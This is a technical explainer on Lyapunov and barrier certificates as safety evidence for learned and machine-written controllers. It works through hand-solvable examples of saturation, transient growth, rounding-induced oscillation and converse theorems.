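# Lyapunov certificates and empirical stability testing as safety evidence for learned and machine-written controllers

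## Stability, safety and what a Lyapunov certificate proves

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine and decides, often many times a second, what the machine's motors, valves or control surfaces should do next. Controllers range from simple cruise control to complicated aircraft autopilots. A controller can steady a machine that would otherwise fall over, but a bad one can shake a machine that was steady without it, so engineers want evidence about a controller before they rely on it.

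Some of the evidence that a controller is safe is mathematical. The best-known form is the Lyapunov certificate, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the underlying idea in 1892. The certificate proves that a controlled machine, as modelled, settles to its target from every state in a stated region. The rest of the evidence comes from tests in which engineers run the controller in simulation or on hardware and watch what happens. How much weight each deserves is now a practical question, because computers produce many controllers that no engineer worked out by hand and that come with no proof.

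### The closed loop and its states

The state of a machine is the set of numbers that, with a model, determine how it moves next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and angular speed. If x is the state, u is the controller's output and ẋ is the rate at which x changes, a model of the machine is a rule ẋ = f(x, u). Once a fixed controller π computes u from x, the machine and controller form a single system with no free input, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which engineers call the closed loop. Stability and safety are properties of the closed loop, not of the controller alone, since a controller that stabilizes one aircraft may fail to stabilize a heavier one.

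An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if undisturbed. It is asymptotically stable if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Convergence alone does not guarantee that they stay near. Pellegrino (2023), in lecture notes on control, gives a system that doubles its state at each step while the state is smaller than 1 and otherwise resets it to zero. Every run ends at zero, but a run that starts at 0.001, or even at one millionth, first climbs past 1, so starting closer to zero does not keep the state close. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium, and for most real machines it does not include every state.

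A system can also stay bounded without converging to any equilibrium. Pellegrino describes an electrical circuit whose only equilibrium is unstable, but its motions stay bounded because the circuit settles into a self-sustained oscillation of fixed size, called a limit cycle. This limit cycle attracts nearby motions, though some limit cycles repel them.

A system is safe if it never leaves its safe set, the set of states the designer allows it to be in. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) defines safety as the requirement that no trajectory beginning in a given starting set ever enters a given unsafe set. This definition does not mention an equilibrium, so a system can be safe without ever settling. A common way to prove safety is to find an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.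 The system is safe if this set contains all the starting states and lies wholly within the safe set.

Physical limits complicate this. Saturation is the point at which an actuator can push no harder, or move no faster, whatever command it receives. The operating envelope is the range of speeds, loads and disturbances in which the controller is meant to work, and the machine can behave very differently across that range. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was slightly unstable at supersonic speeds and much more unstable at subsonic speeds. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) puts the worst divergence rate at 6 per second, at which a small pitch error doubles about every 0.12 seconds. Evidence from supersonic flight alone would not have shown that a controller could stabilize the aircraft at subsonic speeds.

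### Learned and machine-synthesised controllers

A learned controller is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets. In reinforcement learning, the procedure tries actions and adjusts the network towards those that earn a higher score. In imitation learning, it adjusts the network to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power system regulation among the uses of learned controllers. According to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), these controllers usually perform impressively on hard problems but offer less transparency and no guarantee of safety or stability.

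A machine-synthesised controller is code, or a set of gains (the multipliers that turn a measured error into a command), that a computer produced by search, with a solver or with a language model. Some synthesis methods supply only the controller, while others also supply a proof. Edwards and colleagues, for example, search for a controller and its certificate together and use a solver to check the result.

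Concern about automating controller design predates neural networks. In an article based on a 1989 lecture, Stein described a designer who sets a few weights, lets an optimiser produce the control law, lets a code generator write the program, and powers the system on without looking at what has happened to the loop. He reported that the result was all too often "a rude surprise". The optimisers he had in mind came with stability theorems, but they obscured the physical hardware from the designer, in particular how fast it could respond.

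### Lyapunov's conditions

It is easy to see that a pendulum with friction at the pivot will end up hanging still, even though its equations have no convenient solution. Tedrake (2024) proves this in *Underactuated Robotics*, his MIT course notes, using the pendulum's energy. Friction drains energy at the rate b times the square of the angular speed, where b measures the friction, so the energy can never rise and the pendulum must come to rest.

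Lyapunov's step was to replace physical energy with any function V of the state that has the right shape. Let D be a region around the equilibrium. V is a Lyapunov function on D if:

- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state in D;
- V̇, the rate at which V changes along the motion, is negative at every state in D other than the equilibrium.

The rate V̇ is the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity given by the model, V̇ = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)). Given the model, one can compute V̇ at any state without solving for the motion. Checking an inequality at each state can therefore prove a claim about the whole future of every motion.

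Convergence follows in three steps. First, let c be a value for which the sublevel set of V, meaning all states where V ≤ c, is bounded and lies inside D. This set is invariant, because a motion that starts in it could leave only if V rose above c, and V only falls. Second, any ball around the equilibrium contains such a set if c is small enough, so motions that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close. Third, V keeps falling but cannot drop below zero, so it must approach some limit L. If L were positive, the state would stay in the set where V lies between L and c. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so V̇ is at most −m there for some fixed m > 0. V would then fall by at least m every second and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium because that is the only state in the sublevel set where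 V = 0.

The argument proves convergence only from states in the sublevel set, not from all of D. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in D may leave D even while V is decreasing, and enter states where nobody has checked the conditions. Edwards and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov function alone shows that some region of attraction exists, but not how large it is. Proving convergence from a particular set of starting states requires a sublevel set that contains them all and throughout which the conditions hold.

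The pendulum's energy stops falling for an instant each time the pendulum reverses, which breaks the strict condition V̇ < 0. Under LaSalle's invariance principle, if V̇ is never positive on a bounded sublevel set, motions that start there still converge to the largest invariant set on which V̇ = 0. For a pendulum, that set contains only the equilibria, because the pendulum cannot stay at the end of a swing. For a digital controller that acts in steps, Li and colleagues use the condition V(next state) < V(current state).

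A Lyapunov certificate, then, is a Lyapunov function with a proof that its conditions hold throughout a stated region of a stated model.

### A complete example

The system ẋ = x + u has one state variable, x, which moves away from zero without control. The controller applies u = −2x, but its actuator saturates at ±1, so u equals −2x only while x lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Above that range u stays at −1, and below it u stays at +1. With V = x², the rate V̇ is 2xẋ, and the closed loop has three pieces.

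| State | Actual command u | Motion ẋ | V̇ for V = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below −1/2 | +1 | x + 1 | 2x(x + 1) |
| x from −1/2 to 1/2 | −2x | −x | −2x² |
| x above 1/2 | −1 | x − 1 | 2x(x − 1) |

In the middle piece, V̇ is negative except at zero. For 1/2 < x < 1, the factor x − 1 is negative, so V still decreases, and by symmetry it also decreases for −1 < x < −1/2. V = x² therefore decreases at every state with 0 < |x| < 1. Every starting state in that range lies in a sublevel set x² ≤ c with c < 1, so the three-step argument shows that its trajectory converges to zero.

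The system has two more equilibria, at x = 1 and x = −1, where the full command exactly cancels the drift. Both are unstable. From a starting state x₀ > 1, the motion is x(t) = 1 + (x₀ − 1)eᵗ, which grows without limit. The region of attraction is exactly −1 < x < 1, and the certificate covers all of it.

Near the edge, runs that will succeed and runs that will fail look alike at first. Runs that start at 0.99 and 1.01 have moved only to 0.973 and 1.027 after one unit of time, but by 4.6 units they have reached 0.25 and 2.

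No other control law would widen the region. When x exceeds 1, even the strongest available push leaves ẋ = x − 1, which is positive. Stein states the general result that an unstable machine under bounded control is only locally stable, whether the bound applies to the size of the command or to its rate of change. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) contains a similar theorem about exponential stability, the stricter property that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. If the uncontrolled system is unstable, no finite bound on the control allows exponential stability from every starting state.

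Real machines such as tokamaks, fusion devices that hold hot plasma in a magnetic field, share this structure. An elongated plasma has one unstable vertical motion. In *Enhancing the Control of Tokamaks via a Continuous Nonlinear Control Law*, Favez (2004) explains that when a large disturbance saturates the voltage supply, the controller can lose the plasma, which then moves vertically and hits the vessel wall. He proposed a control law whose region of attraction, in the linear model, is as large as any controller could achieve under the same voltage limit.

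Stein's simulation of a controller for the X-29 aircraft shows the effect of a rate limit. Stein applied step commands of increasing size. The response was proportionate for small commands, with about 100 per cent overshoot, but larger commands saturated the rate of the control surfaces, and with very little further increase the simulated aircraft diverged. Tests using only the small commands would have given no warning of this.

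### Linearisation

A closed loop with ten or fifty state variables can't be written out in a few lines. The standard shortcut is to approximate it near the equilibrium by a linear system ẋ = Ax, where x is now the deviation from equilibrium and A is a matrix. According to the chapter summary in Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, the linear system is asymptotically stable if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The real parts are the rates at which the system's basic patterns of motion grow, so a pattern decays when its real part is negative.

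When the test succeeds, finding a Lyapunov function takes little extra work. For any symmetric matrix Q with xᵀQx positive at every non-zero x, the equation PA + AᵀP = −Q can be solved for P. Then V = xᵀPx is a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear system, with V̇ = −xᵀQx. In the clipped example, A = −1, so choosing Q = 2 gives P = 1 and the V = x² used above.

The true system, however, has a nonlinear remainder r(x), so ẋ = Ax + r(x) and the same V changes at the rate −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPr(x). Close to the equilibrium, the remainder shrinks faster than x does, so the first term dominates and V falls. Further out, the second term can outweigh the first and V can rise. Tedrake works through the example ẋ = −x + x³. Taking V = ½x² from the linear part gives V̇ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. The region of attraction is again exactly −1 < x < 1, though here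 the limit comes from a cubic force rather than a saturated actuator.

Linearisation thus proves convergence from starts near the equilibrium but does not show how near they must be. In the clipped example the linearised loop is ẋ = −x, which converges from every start. The region of attraction of the actual loop depends on the actuator limit. It is ±1 for a limit of 1, ±1,000 for a limit of 1,000 and ±0.001 for a limit of 0.001, yet the eigenvalue is −1 in all three cases. If an eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero and none has a positive real part, the test is inconclusive. For example, ẋ = −x³ converges and ẋ = x³ diverges, but both linearise to ẋ = 0.

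Unlike linearisation, a full certificate specifies the region it covers, but it also depends on the model. When Tedrake lets the strength of the cubic force vary between 0.75 and 1.5, the region that V = ½x² can guarantee for every value in that range shrinks from ±1 to about ±0.82. In the clipped example, if the machine drifts at 1.25x instead of x, the true region of attraction is ±0.8, and a certificate correctly derived for the original drift is wrong about every start between 0.8 and 1 from zero.

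### Barriers and disturbances

A barrier certificate proves safety without proving convergence. It is a function B that is positive on every forbidden state, zero or negative on every starting state, and falling wherever B = 0. A trajectory from a starting state to a forbidden one would have to raise B through zero, where B can only fall. In the clipped example, suppose starting states lie within ±0.5 and states of size 0.9 or more are forbidden. Then B = x² − 0.64 is a barrier certificate, because it has the required signs on both sets and changes at the rate −0.32 at x = ±0.8, where it equals zero.

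Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method for this kind of safety problem in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, and they required the boundary condition to hold under every disturbance the designer allows for. Their condition requires only that B not rise where B = 0, which is slightly too weak. The system ẋ = 1 moves from −1 to 1, yet B = x³ satisfies the condition because its rate of change is zero at x = 0. Edwards and colleagues fix this by requiring B to fall strictly. Every Lyapunov function yields a family of barriers through its sublevel sets, as Dawson and colleagues note, but a barrier need not yield a Lyapunov function.

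Input-to-state stability extends Lyapunov's idea to systems under continuing disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or a changing load. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, defines it by bounding the size of the state at each moment by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and fades with time, and the second depends only on the largest disturbance so far. An equivalent condition is that there exists an energy-like function V with V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|d|), where x is the state, d is the disturbance, and α and γ are functions that increase from zero without limit. Once the state is large enough, the decay from the α term outweighs the effect of any bounded disturbance.

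Convergence without disturbances does not imply this property. In Sontag's example, ẋ = −arctan x + d, the state converges to zero from any starting point when d = 0. But the restoring force never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so a steady push of 2 drives the state to infinity. The clipped loop diverges under a smaller push. A steady push of 0.4 only shifts its resting point from 0 to 0.4, but a push of 0.6 is more than the actuator can counteract, and the state diverges even if it starts at rest at zero.

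### Two claims about evidence

A common view is that a controller without a stability proof is unsafe. In *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificate from Data*, which tries to learn certificates from an airliner's recorded altitude, Shen (2025) writes that such a controller is "regarded as unsafe and unsuitable for deployment in high-precision applications".

Taken literally, this claim cannot be right, partly because, as Shen concedes, failure to find a Lyapunov function does not show that a system is unstable. The clipped loop, for example, converged from every start between −1 and 1 before anyone wrote down V = x². The claim is more defensible if it means that engineers are not justified in treating a controller as safe without a proof. Whether that is true depends on what other evidence they have and whether the missing proof concerns the property they need.

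A proof can also be weaker than its name suggests. Shen's paper calls its criterion input-to-state stability, but the criterion requires only V̇ ≤ ε for some positive constant ε, with no decay term. This allows V to increase at rate ε forever, so a controller can meet the criterion while its errors grow without bound.

Li and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot supply the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. The basic reason, given in a Caltech thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, is that the state can take infinitely many values, so nobody can simulate them all. Teams nevertheless assume that enough testing makes a proof unnecessary whenever they deploy a controller because its outputs stayed bounded, nothing oscillated and runs across the operating envelope succeeded.

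That objection is sound, but in the clipped loop two runs are nearly enough. Motions along a line cannot overtake one another, because two motions that reach the same state share the same future. If the runs from −0.99 and 0.99 both converge to zero, every run that starts between them stays between them and converges to zero too, so two tests settle infinitely many cases. With two or more state variables, motions can pass around each other, and extending the result from tested to untested states requires another argument. Tedrake similarly notes that checking Lyapunov's conditions at many sample points could establish them beyond those points, given added assumptions about how smoothly the functions vary between them.

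## Stable but unsafe, safe but not stable

A machine can break a limit before settling at its target, and it can stay within its limits forever without settling. Two examples that can be solved by hand show when a Lyapunov certificate is enough to prove a controller safe and which other proofs work when no such certificate exists.

### A stable loop that breaks its limit

In the closed loop ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 20x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, each variable would decay to zero by itself, but a positive x₂ pushes x₁ up while it lasts. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the loop converges to zero from every starting state.

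From x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the solution is x₂ = e⁻ᵗ and x₁ = 20te⁻ᵗ. The value of x₁ climbs to 20/e, about 7.36, at t = 1, then falls back towards zero. If the machine must keep x₁ below 5, it breaks that limit from about t = 0.36 to t = 2.15. A test that recorded only the end of the run would miss the violation, because x₁ is down to 0.009 by t = 10.

This is called transient growth. Eigenvalues determine the size of the state at every moment only if the matrix is normal, meaning its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. The review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains that for other matrices, the state can grow for a time even though every eigenvalue is negative. If the symmetric part of the matrix, ½(A + Aᵀ), has a positive eigenvalue, some starting states must grow at first. In the example, the symmetric part's largest eigenvalue is 9, so the worst starting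 state initially grows at a rate of 9, although in the long run every state decays at a rate of 1.

The eigenvalues do not limit the peak. Replacing the 20 with 2,000 would raise the peak to 736 and leave both eigenvalues at −1. In fluid dynamics, according to *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023), small disturbances can grow by several orders of magnitude before they decay. The peak can also come late, so checking a single step is not enough. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through a similar pair of variables in discrete time and treats growth over many steps separately from growth in one step.

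### When a certificate is enough

A Lyapunov function can still prove some limits for this loop. Let V = x₁² + c·x₂². Its rate of change is V̇ = −2x₁² + 40x₁x₂ − 2c·x₂², which is negative at every non-zero state exactly when c > 100. With c = 121, V is 121 at the starting state (0, 1), so the motion from there stays in the sublevel set V ≤ 121. In that set x₁² ≤ 121, so x₁ never exceeds 11. The certificate therefore proves that the loop respects a limit of 12.

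The same argument works for any Lyapunov certificate with a sublevel set that contains all the starting states and lies inside the safe set. Three further conditions must hold for the proof to apply to the machine as well as the model.

The model has to be accurate. If the true coupling is 40 instead of 20, x₁ peaks at 14.7 and exceeds the limit of 12, although the eigenvalues are the same. Disturbances have to stay within a bound the proof allows for. A steady push that changes the second equation to ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 1 holds x₂ at 1, and x₁ then rises towards 20, so the loop settles beyond the limit even though it is as stable as before. Finally, the code has to compute the control law the engineers analysed, and the actuator has to carry it out. Rounding alone can turn a loop that converges in one step into one that never converges, as the second example will show.

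### Sufficient but not necessary

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so a loop that fails them may still be safe.

Suppose the limit on x₁ is 8. The run peaks at 7.36, within the limit. But V = x₁² + c·x₂² equals c at the starting state, and the sublevel set V ≤ c extends to x₁ = √c. Since c must be greater than 100, no function of this form can guarantee a bound tighter than 10. Adding a cross term does not help. With V = x₁² + 2b·x₁x₂ + c·x₂², V never rises only if c ≥ 100 + b², and the best bound is still 10, reached at b = 0. *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints* (2020) uses quadratic functions in the same way to bound growth in fluid flows, and notes that such bounds are conservative in general.

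A different kind of function does prove the limit of 8. On this run x₂ is always positive, so let G = x₁ + 20x₂ ln x₂. Differentiating gives Ġ = −G. Let B = G − 0.5.

- At the starting state, G = 0, so B = −0.5.
- Wherever B = 0, G = 0.5, so B falls at a rate of 0.5.
- The term 20x₂ ln x₂ is never below −7.36, so wherever x₁ is 8 or more, B is at least 0.14.

B is therefore a barrier certificate, and the loop can never reach x₁ = 8. An engineer who searched only among quadratic Lyapunov functions would have found no proof and might have rejected a safe controller.

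### A safe loop that never settles

The second example is a discrete-time system with a single state x, which updates as x⁺ = 1.1x + u. Without control, an error grows by 10 per cent at each step. The command u = −1.1x would cancel the error in one step, and V = x² certifies that ideal loop. Suppose the actuator can apply only whole-number values of u. Rounding the command to the nearest whole number gives u = −round(1.1x), and the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x − round(1.1x).

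The safety proof takes one line: no number is more than 0.5 from the nearest whole number, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.5 whatever x was.

A run from 0.1 looks like this:

| Step | x | 1.1x | Command u | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0 | 0.121 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 0.418 | 0.459 | 0 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 0.459 | 0.505 | −1 | −0.495 |
| 17 | −0.495 | −0.544 | +1 | 0.456 |
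| 18 | 0.456 | 0.502 | −1 | −0.498 |
| 19 | −0.498 | −0.548 | +1 | 0.452 |
| 20 | 0.452 | 0.497 | 0 | 0.497 |

For sixteen steps the error grows and the actuator does nothing, because the required correction is less than half the actuator's step size. After that, x jumps about inside the band. It can't reach zero, because 1.1x would have to be a whole number, and within the band that is true only at x = 0. It can't settle anywhere else either, because zero is the only state that the loop leaves unchanged.

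Zero is therefore an unstable equilibrium, so no Lyapunov certificate can exist for it. If the machine tolerates errors of up to 0.6, the loop is still safe from every start in that range. A rule that required a stability proof would reject this controller even though its instability does no harm.

### Where such loops occur

Many ordinary machines behave like this. A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm, so the temperature cycles between the two switching points and never settles.

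Spacecraft thrusters often have a dead band, a range of pointing errors within which they do not fire. When the craft drifts to one edge of the band, a short burst sends it drifting towards the other. Designers accept the drift because constant small corrections would waste fuel. The rounded loop is a simple version of this. Once inside its band, it uses only the commands −1, 0 and +1, and the command is 0 while |x| is below about 0.45.

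Digital quantisation has a similar effect at a smaller scale. A sensor that reports in whole units can't register an error much smaller than one unit, so if the machine is unstable, the error grows until the reading changes. A walking robot is meant to keep tipping forward and catching itself, and a good gait is a limit cycle rather than an equilibrium. Aircraft can also fly with some instability. Certification rules allow certain slow divergences, and the X-15 research aircraft had a controller designed to work near the edge of instability.

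Learned controllers can also be safe but poor at settling. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks together, one as a controller and the other as a barrier certificate, then used a solver to check the barrier conditions. In one of their tasks, a car moving at constant speed has to follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line, pointing within about 11 degrees of the right direction, and must never stray more than 5 units or 90 degrees. Their controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly on stability, since a car that weaves within these limits meets the safety requirement just as well as one that settles on the line. They added a stability term to the training loss to improve this.

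### Proofs that do not need convergence

For the rounded loop, the band from −0.5 to 0.5 is an invariant set, which is enough to prove safety. The same proof can be written as a barrier certificate, B(x) = max(0, |x| − 0.5), which is zero throughout the band and positive outside it. For discrete-time systems, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 safety problems, requires that B never increase from one step to the next. Here the next value of B is always zero, so the condition holds at every state.

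A thermostat needs slightly more, because the temperature obeys one equation when the heater is on and another when it is off. Prajna and Jadbabaie handled such switching systems by giving each mode its own barrier function, which has to meet the usual barrier conditions only at states that can occur in that mode. When the system switches, the new mode's function must start at zero or below if the old one was.

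Suppose the heater switches off at 21 degrees and on at 19, the room starts between those temperatures, and it must stay between 18 and 22. Let B = (T − 20)² − 2.25 in both modes, where T is the temperature. B is negative at every starting temperature, positive at every forbidden one, and zero at 18.5 and 21.5 degrees. At 18.5 the heater is on and the room is warming, so B falls. At 21.5 the heater is off and the room is cooling, so B also falls. Switching doesn't change the temperature or B, so B can't become positive. The proof doesn't require an exact model of the room, only that it warms whenever the heater is on and cools whenever the heater is off. If the room cools with the heater on, as it might on a very cold night, the proof no longer applies.

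Ultimate boundedness is the natural replacement for asymptotic stability when small errors persist. A system is ultimately bounded if every run from the stated starting region enters a bounded set within a finite time and then stays there. To prove this for a continuous system, one finds an energy-like function V that decreases at no less than some fixed rate wherever it is above a chosen level c. Every run then reaches the set V ≤ c and cannot leave it. V need not decrease inside that set, so the system may oscillate or drift there.

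Engineers can handle rounding by writing the actual command as the ideal command plus an error e. In the example, the ideal command cancels the state exactly, so x⁺ = e, which is at most 0.5 in size. An outside disturbance of up to 0.05 per step would widen the bound to 0.55. An actuator with steps of 0.01 would shrink the original bound to 0.005, so a designer can choose the step size to suit the error the machine tolerates. Saturation still limits the region, because if the actuator can produce only −1, 0 and +1, a run that starts beyond 10 grows without limit.

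For walking gaits, engineers use a return map. They record the state once per step, for instance each time a foot strikes the ground, and the map takes each recorded state to the next. A repeating gait corresponds to a state that the map leaves unchanged. The gait attracts nearby motions if every eigenvalue of the map, linearised at that state, has magnitude below 1.

A simpler example is a point that circles the origin once per unit of time while its distance r from the origin changes at the rate ṙ = r(1 − r). The circle r = 1 is a limit cycle. Solving the equation for one lap gives the return map, which takes r to er/(1 + (e − 1)r). Starting from r = 0.5, the distances after the first three laps are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Close to the cycle, each lap multiplies the deviation from r = 1 by 1/e, about 0.37, so the cycle is attracting. The equilibrium at the origin is unstable.

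Like linearisation around an equilibrium, the eigenvalue test does not show how large a stumble the gait can survive. It also uses only one state per step, so it does not show whether the swinging foot scrapes the floor between strikes. A barrier certificate or a simulation is more useful for checking that.

### When a safe system must have a barrier

Converse theorems show that, for certain kinds of systems, every safe system has a barrier certificate. For these systems, requiring a certificate does not, in principle, rule out any safe controller.

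In discrete time the result is easy to prove. Let B be 0 at every state that the system can reach from its starting states and 1 at every other state. Reachable states lead only to reachable states, so B never rises. If the system is safe, it cannot reach any forbidden state, so B is 1 at all of them. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that having a barrier certificate is necessary and sufficient for safety in discrete time, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives a similar equivalence for systems under disturbances. The proof does not require B to be continuous, so it also applies to the rounded loop.

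In continuous time, B has to be differentiable and fall strictly wherever it equals zero, and some safe systems then have no barrier. The simplest example is ẋ = 0, a system that does not move. It is safe if it starts at 0 and the state 1 is forbidden. But a continuous B that is zero or negative at 0 and positive at 1 must equal zero somewhere between them, and B can't fall there because the state never changes. The system is also fragile, since any steady push to the right, however small, would eventually carry it to 1.

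Prajna and Rantzer (2005) proved an early converse theorem in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, but they assumed that some function decreases along every motion throughout the region under study. No region containing an equilibrium or a limit cycle can satisfy this, because a function that keeps decreasing around a cycle can't return to its starting value. They extended the result to systems that converge to one equilibrium from every state, provided that the starting and forbidden sets are closed and bounded and exclude the equilibrium. The extension covers the first example if the forbidden states lie in a bounded region, but it doesn't cover thermostats or gaits.

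In *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, Ratschan (2017) removed that restriction by assuming robust safety instead. A system is robustly safe if it remains safe when any disturbance up to some fixed positive size, however small, is added to its velocity. Ratschan's theorem states that a smooth, robustly safe system has a barrier certificate if the safe region is bounded and the starting and forbidden sets do not touch, even at their edges. The proof measures how long ago each motion entered the set of states reachable under disturbance, or how long it will take to enter. Robustness ensures that a motion crosses the edge of this set at most once, so the measurement is unambiguous, and a smoothed version of it serves as the barrier.

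Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, found that this proof assumes without saying so that the reachable states do not come arbitrarily close to the forbidden ones. For example, the system ẋ = −x + d, with disturbances d of up to 0.2, can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reaches it. If 0.2 is forbidden, the system is safe under those disturbances but has no safety margin.

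With that assumption added, Liu proved the stronger result that the set of states reachable under disturbances of a given size is asymptotically stable under all smaller disturbances. Motions that start just outside the set are therefore drawn into it. The set also has a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the set instead of from a point, and subtracting a constant from that function gives a barrier. A robustly safe system thus converges to a set, but it may keep moving within that set forever. Liu's discrete-time version assumes that nearby states have nearby successors, which rounding violates. The rounded loop still has a Lyapunov function for the band, max(0, |x| − 0.5).

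A system that is safe but not robustly so may not have even a weaker kind of barrier. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022) constructed an example in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*. It is a smooth system in the plane with infinitely many circular limit cycles closing in on the origin, and trajectories between neighbouring circles spiral outwards. Every state except the origin is forbidden, but the system is safe because it starts exactly at the origin, which is an equilibrium.

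If a continuous B never rises along any motion, its value on each circle is no larger than on the circle inside it. The circles shrink towards the origin, where B is zero or negative, so B must be zero or negative on all of them. But the circles consist of forbidden states, where a barrier must be positive, so no such B can be a barrier. Maghenem and Sanfelice showed that a safe system always has a barrier that also depends on time, under mild conditions: the equations are regular enough, solutions continue for all time, and the set of starting states is closed. For discrete-time systems with random disturbances, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves a converse for the task of reaching a target while avoiding forbidden states, with a guaranteed probability over a whole set of starting states.

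The exceptions matter little in practice, since every real machine is subject to small disturbances and a controller that is safe only without them is unreliable. Requiring a barrier certificate is therefore much less restrictive than requiring a Lyapunov certificate for an equilibrium, which would rule out every thermostat. However, a barrier can be hard to find. Taheri and colleagues point out that no algorithm can settle every safety question, even for systems whose velocity is constant within each region of the state space.

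### Asking for both at once

*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) shows when one Lyapunov function can prove both that a machine reaches its target and that it stays safe, with the safe set exactly equal to one of the function's sublevel sets. The theorem assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded, with the target inside it, and that some technical conditions hold near the target. Such a function then exists if and only if a Lyapunov function and a barrier are strictly compatible, meaning that at every point on the edge of the safe set, some single command both lowers the Lyapunov function and pushes the state strictly inwards.

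Safety and stability sometimes conflict whatever the designer does. Mestres and Cortés (2024) show in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* that no strictly compatible pair of certificates exists if the forbidden states include an isolated, bounded patch, such as a pillar in the middle of a room. If every motion stayed in the room, avoided the pillar and converged to the target, the motions would continuously shrink the whole free floor into a small disc without crossing the pillar. A floor with a hole in it cannot shrink that way, so a robot that stays in the room and avoids the pillar must fail to reach the target from some starting point.

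A common method gives priority to safety. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem that requires it to meet the barrier condition but lets it violate the Lyapunov condition for a penalty. Dawson and colleagues warn that this can end in deadlock, when no safe direction leads closer to the target. The robot then stops safely in front of the pillar but never reaches its target.

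## Why a proof may be out of reach for a stable controller

Converse theorems for stability are older than those for barriers. Between them, José Luis Massera in 1949 and Jaroslav Kurzweil in 1956 proved that every asymptotically stable system with reasonably regular equations has a Lyapunov function throughout its region of attraction. A stable controller of this kind that has no certificate therefore still has a Lyapunov function, but nobody has found it or proved that it meets the conditions.

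One way to prove such a theorem is to define V(x) as the integral of a function α along the whole motion that starts at x, where α is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. As time passes, less of the integral remains, so V falls at the rate α. For ẋ = −x, choosing α = x² gives V = x²/2. For ẋ = −x³, the state approaches zero so slowly that the integral of x² is infinite, but α = x⁴ works and again gives V = x²/2. Massera showed that a suitable α always exists.

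The converse theorems are little help to an engineer, because computing their V at a single state requires the entire motion from that state, and Lyapunov's method was appealing because it avoided solving for the motion. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) notes that outside simple classes such as linear systems, these theorems offer little practical insight into finding a Lyapunov function. Computers therefore search within a restricted family, usually polynomials, which may not contain a Lyapunov function for the system.

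### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a simple example, ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y. The variable y decays regardless of x. While y is above 1, x grows, and once y drops below 1, x decays too.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that the system converges from every starting state. It is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and grows without limit in every direction, so all its sublevel sets are bounded. Its rate of change is

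V̇ = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y².

Writing s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1, turns this into

V̇ = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Neither term in the brackets is ever negative, and both are zero only at the origin.

No polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov function for this system. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, solve the equations explicitly. A trajectory that starts at (k, 2k), with k above 1, reaches (e²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, 2) after time ln k. With k = 10, it moves from (10, 20) to about (66 million, 2) in about 2.3 time units. Any Lyapunov function must be smaller at the second point than at the first. The logarithmic one falls from about 405 to 40.

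If V were a polynomial, its value at the starting points would grow no faster than some fixed power of k. At the later points, where y = 2, V must tend to infinity with x, so a polynomial V would grow at least as fast as x², and x there is exponential in k. For large enough k, V would be larger at the later point than at the starting point, but a Lyapunov function must decrease along a trajectory. Ahmadi and El Khadir use the same comparison to rule out ratios of two polynomials.

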